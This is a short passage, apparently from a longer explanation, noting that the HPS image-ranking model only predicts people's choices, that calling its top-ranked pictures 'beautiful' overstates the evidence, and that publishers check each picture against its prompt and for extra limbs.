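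HPS ranks pictures, so it comes closer than the generator to having something like a preference, but it only predicts other people's choices. Calling the results "beautiful" also overstates what is known, since no viewers rated them. A publisher who reads the longer description knows to check each picture against its prompt and count the arms and legs before printing it.
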